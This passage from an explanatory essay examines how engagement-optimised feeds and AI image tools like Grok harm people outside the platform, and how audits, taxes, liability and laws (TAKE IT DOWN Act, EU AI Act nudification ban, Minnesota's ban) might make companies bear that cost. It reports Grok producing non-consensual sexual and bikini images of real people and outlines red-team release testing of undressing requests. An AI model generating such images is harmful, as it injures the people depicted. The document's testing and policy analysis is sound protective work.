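Measuring results over a longer period has a similar weakness. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month experiment at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. Training the recommender to predict which posts people would return to raised clicks on revisited posts by 0.95% to 1.42%. Returning to a recipe a week later is better evidence of its value than a single glance. But people may also return to a cruel picture of a classmate, and the metric still doesn't measure the classmate's distress.

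### Counting people who are not asked

Some surveys do reach people whom a post has harmed. Meta asked samples of Facebook and Instagram users about their experiences over the previous week, including bullying and impersonation, so a bullied person could be counted without having clicked on anything. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. A survey of users still misses people without accounts and those who don't know about a fake picture of themselves.

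Complaint channels can be open to people without accounts. To help someone depicted in a deepfake, a channel should cover copies of the image and any adapter that can make more. The company should also count each justified complaint against the version of the product that made or spread the image, even if an A/B test assigned the complainant to a different version.

People can misuse complaints to silence critics or rivals. Some platforms therefore give less weight to complaints from users who report in bad faith, and LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts human reviewers check first. A platform could hide an alleged sexual deepfake at once and restore it if a reviewer found the complaint false, but leave reported political satire up until the review was complete.

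Complaints usually arrive after the harm, so a company can also set a limit on harm before it starts optimising, then choose the most engaging version within that limit. If it only subtracted a penalty for harm from the engagement score, a version over the limit could still be chosen if it was engaging enough.

Testers could ask a new version of an image generator to undress people in photographs and block its release if it complied too often. If a model refuses all of *n* independent requests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 refusals without a failure. At Grok's peak of nearly 600,000 images a day, one harmful image in every 1,000 would still mean almost 600 a day. Testers also need the authority to stop a release. X's safety staff had warned managers about sexual images before xAI added the editing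 tools.

The only step of this kind in Social Media Today's list of platform changes is Instagram's removal of an option to generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles. The change prevents some harm without waiting for a complaint, but it also takes the feature away from friends who were happy to appear in each other's pictures.

Audits can look for harm that no individual reports. A platform could assign whole towns, rather than individual users, to two versions of a feed and survey the residents, including people who don't use the platform. If one version damaged local news or spread false accusations, the two groups of towns would differ. An ordinary A/B test would miss this damage because it affects both groups of users. A town-level experiment needs many towns and a lot of time, and it exposes some residents to possible harm without their individual consent.

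An audit also needs to continue after a change ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment with a temporary campaign for social good on a platform. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from it, and engagement rose and stayed higher after the campaign ended. A company that measured only the immediate response would have missed the lasting increase.

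For chatbots, researchers could recruit both people in a quarrel, with their consent, and give one of them either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They could then ask the other person whether they received an apology and whether the relationship improved. This would cost far more than counting thumbs-up votes, and it would probably miss the worst conflicts, in which the two people would not both agree to take part.

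## Can law or taxes make companies bear the cost to outsiders?

A company has little reason to pay for research like that, or to choose a less engaging product, while other people suffer the harm. Governments have five main ways to change this. They can tax the harm, let injured people sue, require companies to remove harmful material, ban a product or design feature, or use competition policy to help users switch to a rival.

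### Putting a price on harm

A Pigouvian tax is set to match the cost of an externality. In the earlier example, version A of a feed earned the platform 10, while version B earned 12 but cost outsiders 3. A charge of 3 on B cuts the platform's return to 9, so the platform chooses A. The charge would also stop the subscription service from choosing version C, which would earn it 6 after the charge, compared with 8 from A.

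A general tax on revenue would not have this effect, because the charge has to depend on the harm. If the government took 10% of everything the platform earned, the platform would keep 9 from A and 10.8 from B, so it would still choose B.

Setting the right charge is difficult when nobody has measured the harm. In this example any charge above 2 is enough, so a rough estimate would do. But if a regulator estimated the harm at only 1 and charged that amount, B would still earn 11 and the platform would keep B.

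Charging too much can also make people worse off. Suppose version D earns the platform 14, is worth 12 to users and costs outsiders 3. Users and outsiders together gain 9 from D, compared with 8 from A. A charge of 3 would leave the platform with 11, so it would choose D. A charge of 5 would leave it with 9, so it would choose A instead.

To set such a charge for false accusations, a regulator would have to find people like the dentist and estimate the value of their lost income and distress. Platforms hold much of the relevant data and would have a reason to report low numbers. The money would go to the government unless the law required it to be paid to the victims.

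### Letting injured people sue

With liability, a court estimates the harm in each case and the company pays the injured person. But many people never sue. If only one in ten victims wins a case and receives exactly what she lost, the company pays a tenth of the harm. In the example, that is a charge of 0.3, which leaves version B earning 11.7. Courts would have to award ten times each victim's loss to bring the average charge back to 3.

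In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. It less clearly protects a company whose own chatbot makes the images, as in the lawsuits against xAI over Grok. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Arrests may deter some users, but they don't change what xAI earns from Grok.

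### Why the student experiment points to design limits

In their Brookings brief, Bursztyn and his colleagues consider a tax on social media use. The students' answers imply that a tax high enough to end all use in the sample would leave the average student better off. They call such a tax unrealistic and probably undesirable, because many students value the apps. Bursztyn and his colleagues think a smaller tax could help, but the right size is hard to work out.

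Taxing use is difficult partly because each user affects other people in two ways. If a student quits TikTok, friends who still use it lose her company there, while classmates who don't use it miss out on less. A tax that reduces use can therefore hurt people who stay on the app and help those who were never on it. People who leave because of the tax could end up better or worse off. Governments would also have to decide whether to tax all use or only heavy use, and companies might hide the tax from users or pay them enough to offset it.

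Bursztyn and his colleagues make a stronger case for limiting features that exploit the fear of missing out. TikTok, for instance, doesn't show video comments to people without accounts, and X doesn't show them full threads. Such features can win new users without improving the app for anyone. Banning them would reduce the pressure on non-users to join while leaving the app available to people who enjoy it. They also suggest changing the default number and type of notifications, and letting groups such as college students agree on hours without social media.

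The experiment supports these proposals only indirectly, because it didn't test any of these features. Some of the economists founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in one of the remedies they discuss.

They are cautious about competition policy because breaking up a large platform might not reduce students' fear of missing out. Students could feel pressure to join several smaller platforms instead.

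### When a stronger rival makes feeds worse

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) shows how competition can harm users, even though it lets them leave a harmful platform. In its model, a dominant platform and a smaller rival each choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. "Rational" users consider this harm when choosing a platform, while "naive" users ignore it. If both platforms show the same amount, users are better off on the dominant one.

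The dominant platform can limit harmful content to keep all its users, or it can let the rational ones leave and earn as much as possible from the naive ones. Once the rational users have left, it has no reason to limit harmful content. The rival can then show more of it too, because its users have no better platform to switch to.

This invented example uses the model's formulas. With no harmful content, the dominant platform is worth 6 to each user and the rival is worth 4. As harmful content grows from none of the feed to all of it, these values fall steadily by 8, and revenue per user rises steadily to double its starting level. Rational users make up 40% of all users. A new rule, such as one that lets people take their data with them, then raises the rival's value from 4 to 5.

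| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the dominant platform's feed | 25% | 81% |
| Value to a rational user | 4 | 2.3 |
| Value to a naive user | 4 | −0.5 |

Before the rule, the dominant platform keeps all users by matching the value of 4 that its rival could offer. After the rule, it would have to offer 5 to keep them all, and it can earn more by concentrating on the naive users. Neither platform then has a single best choice, so both vary their feeds at random, which is why the figures in the last column are averages.

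The same rule would help if 60% of users were rational. The dominant platform would then cut its harmful share to 12.5% to keep them, and every user's value would rise from 4 to 5. In an earlier version of their paper, Banchio and colleagues cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have such self-control problems, so the rational share could be as low as 40%. But people with self-control problems don't necessarily ignore all harm, so nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

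Banchio and colleagues conclude that governments should combine competition policy with content rules and efforts to make users more aware of harm. They also suggest that banning young teenagers from social media, as Australia has done for under-16s, might improve feeds for adults by raising the share of rational users.

The harm in this model falls only on users, so even if all of them were rational, competition might not protect the dentist.

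### Which laws can an outsider use?

Most current laws require companies to remove material, assess risks or change a product, rather than taxing harm. The table shows whether people who don't use a service can invoke each law, and whether the law affects the company's incentives or only its output.

| Law | Can a non-user invoke it? | Incentive or output? |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes, by requesting removal of an intimate image of themselves | Mainly output |
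| EU Digital Services Act | Partly, by reporting illegal content | Both, for the largest platforms |
| EU AI Act's nudification ban | Yes, by complaining to a national authority | Incentive to release an unsafe tool |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, by reporting illegal content about themselves | Both, through duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Minnesota's nudification ban (on hold) | Yes, by suing | Incentive to offer an unsafe tool |
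| California's companion chatbot law | Possibly, by suing over an injury | Some design features |
| New York's and California's feed laws | No, the state enforces them | Ranking, but only for minors |

### Removal on request

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person in it asks, even if that person has no account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement, which took effect in May 2026. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reports that the agency says the requirement covers deepfakes and copies of the image.

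If a platform misses the deadline, she can report it to the FTC, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but the Act doesn't let her sue the platform for damages. In May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

The 48 hours start only after she finds the image and asks for its removal. At its peak rate, Grok could have published nearly 1.2 million more images in 48 hours. The duty also doesn't change the ranking formula, so a cruel picture can keep gaining views until the platform takes it down. It covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it wouldn't help the dentist and probably wouldn't help a woman whom Grok had put in a bikini.

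Britain's Online Safety Act gives outsiders a more explicit role by requiring platforms to let "affected persons" report illegal content. The term includes people who don't use the service but are the subject of the content. Companies must also assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. However, the Act gives victims no general right to compensation, and Ofcom doesn't settle individual complaints.

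### Europe's rules on risky design

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content to a platform, even without an account. But the rights to complain to a regulator and seek compensation belong to "recipients of the service", so a non-user may have to rely on national law.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks created by their systems, including those that rank posts, and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. This could make a company consider outsiders before it releases a feature. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push recommendations broke the law, as Banchio and colleagues note. That finding concerned compulsive use, which mainly harms users.

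The first fine under the Act also had little to do with outsiders. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation. Among other things, it objected that X's blue tick marks were deceptive and could expose users to scams. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is still challenging the fine in court. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge.

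Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She thinks the Act's existing duty to assess risks should have helped prevent the flood of Grok images. She sees the Commission's unfinished investigation as a test of whether that duty has any practical effect.

### Bans on nudification tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) nevertheless bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. These measures might include filtering requests, checking outputs and acting on reports of misuse.

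The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €700 million if it released a tool without adequate safeguards. Unlike a duty to remove content, that risk gives the company a reason to act before anyone is harmed.

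The ban excludes pictures that leave a person's intimate parts covered, so it wouldn't apply to many of the bikini images that users requested from Grok. It also doesn't provide compensation for victims, although they may still have claims under national law.

Minnesota went further by letting victims sue for damages. Its law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that add an exposed intimate part to a photograph of an identifiable person, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If a court treated each image as a separate violation, a company could owe $500 million for 1,000 images.

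xAI sued on 27 July 2026, a few days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also concluded that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

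On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, so we don't know whether the judges think the law violates free speech.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt strongly dislikes nudification apps but thinks Minnesota's law against them is far too broad. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The older law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and it had exceptions for journalism, research and medical treatment. The EU's ban has some similar limits, allowing images made with consent, some medical uses and art that isn't realistic. A narrower Minnesota law might therefore still protect most victims and have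 a better chance in court.

### Laws on feeds and companion chatbots

Some American laws restrict engagement optimisation directly, but they mainly protect children who use the products. New York's SAFE for Kids Act restricts feeds that rank posts using a minor's data unless a parent consents, and California's SB 976 has similar rules. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of the California law to stand but blocked a provision on like counts. These laws could reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful feeds, but a false story about a dentist, for example, could still spread among adults.

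California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Lawmakers removed a requirement in an earlier draft that operators take steps against features that encourage more use. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This might help a user's relatives in some cases, but the law does not require chatbots to treat them fairly.

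In September 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should act against advertising systems whose optimisation helps impersonation scams spread. Such action would be closer to the source of the problem. The businesses and public bodies that scammers impersonate are outsiders because they take no part in the clicks on these ads.

### Over-removal, costs and moving elsewhere

Penalties for leaving harmful material online can encourage platforms to remove lawful material too, which creates a new externality because the people who posted it bear the loss. Suppose a platform thinks a complaint about an image has a 5% chance of being valid, and that ignoring a valid complaint would cost $50,000. Leaving the image up then has an expected cost of $2,500, while removing it may cost only a few cents in lost advertising. The platform will remove it even though the complaint is probably wrong. The TAKE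 IT DOWN Act adds to this incentive by protecting platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith.

Compliance is expensive as well. The EU passed the regulation containing the nudification ban mainly to simplify the AI Act, after the burden on companies had proved heavier than expected. A large company can spread the cost of filters and reviewers over millions of users, but a volunteer who publishes an open model can't. The EU partly accounts for this by judging safeguards according to the particular system and how its provider distributes it.

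People may also move to hosts that ignore the rules, as users did when they copied Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face. Unlike one company's policy, a law can cover both sites, but it has little effect on files people have already downloaded or on hosts in countries that won't cooperate. Driving the tools off large platforms could still reduce the harm, because making and publishing a sexual picture of a classmate would again take more effort than writing a public reply.
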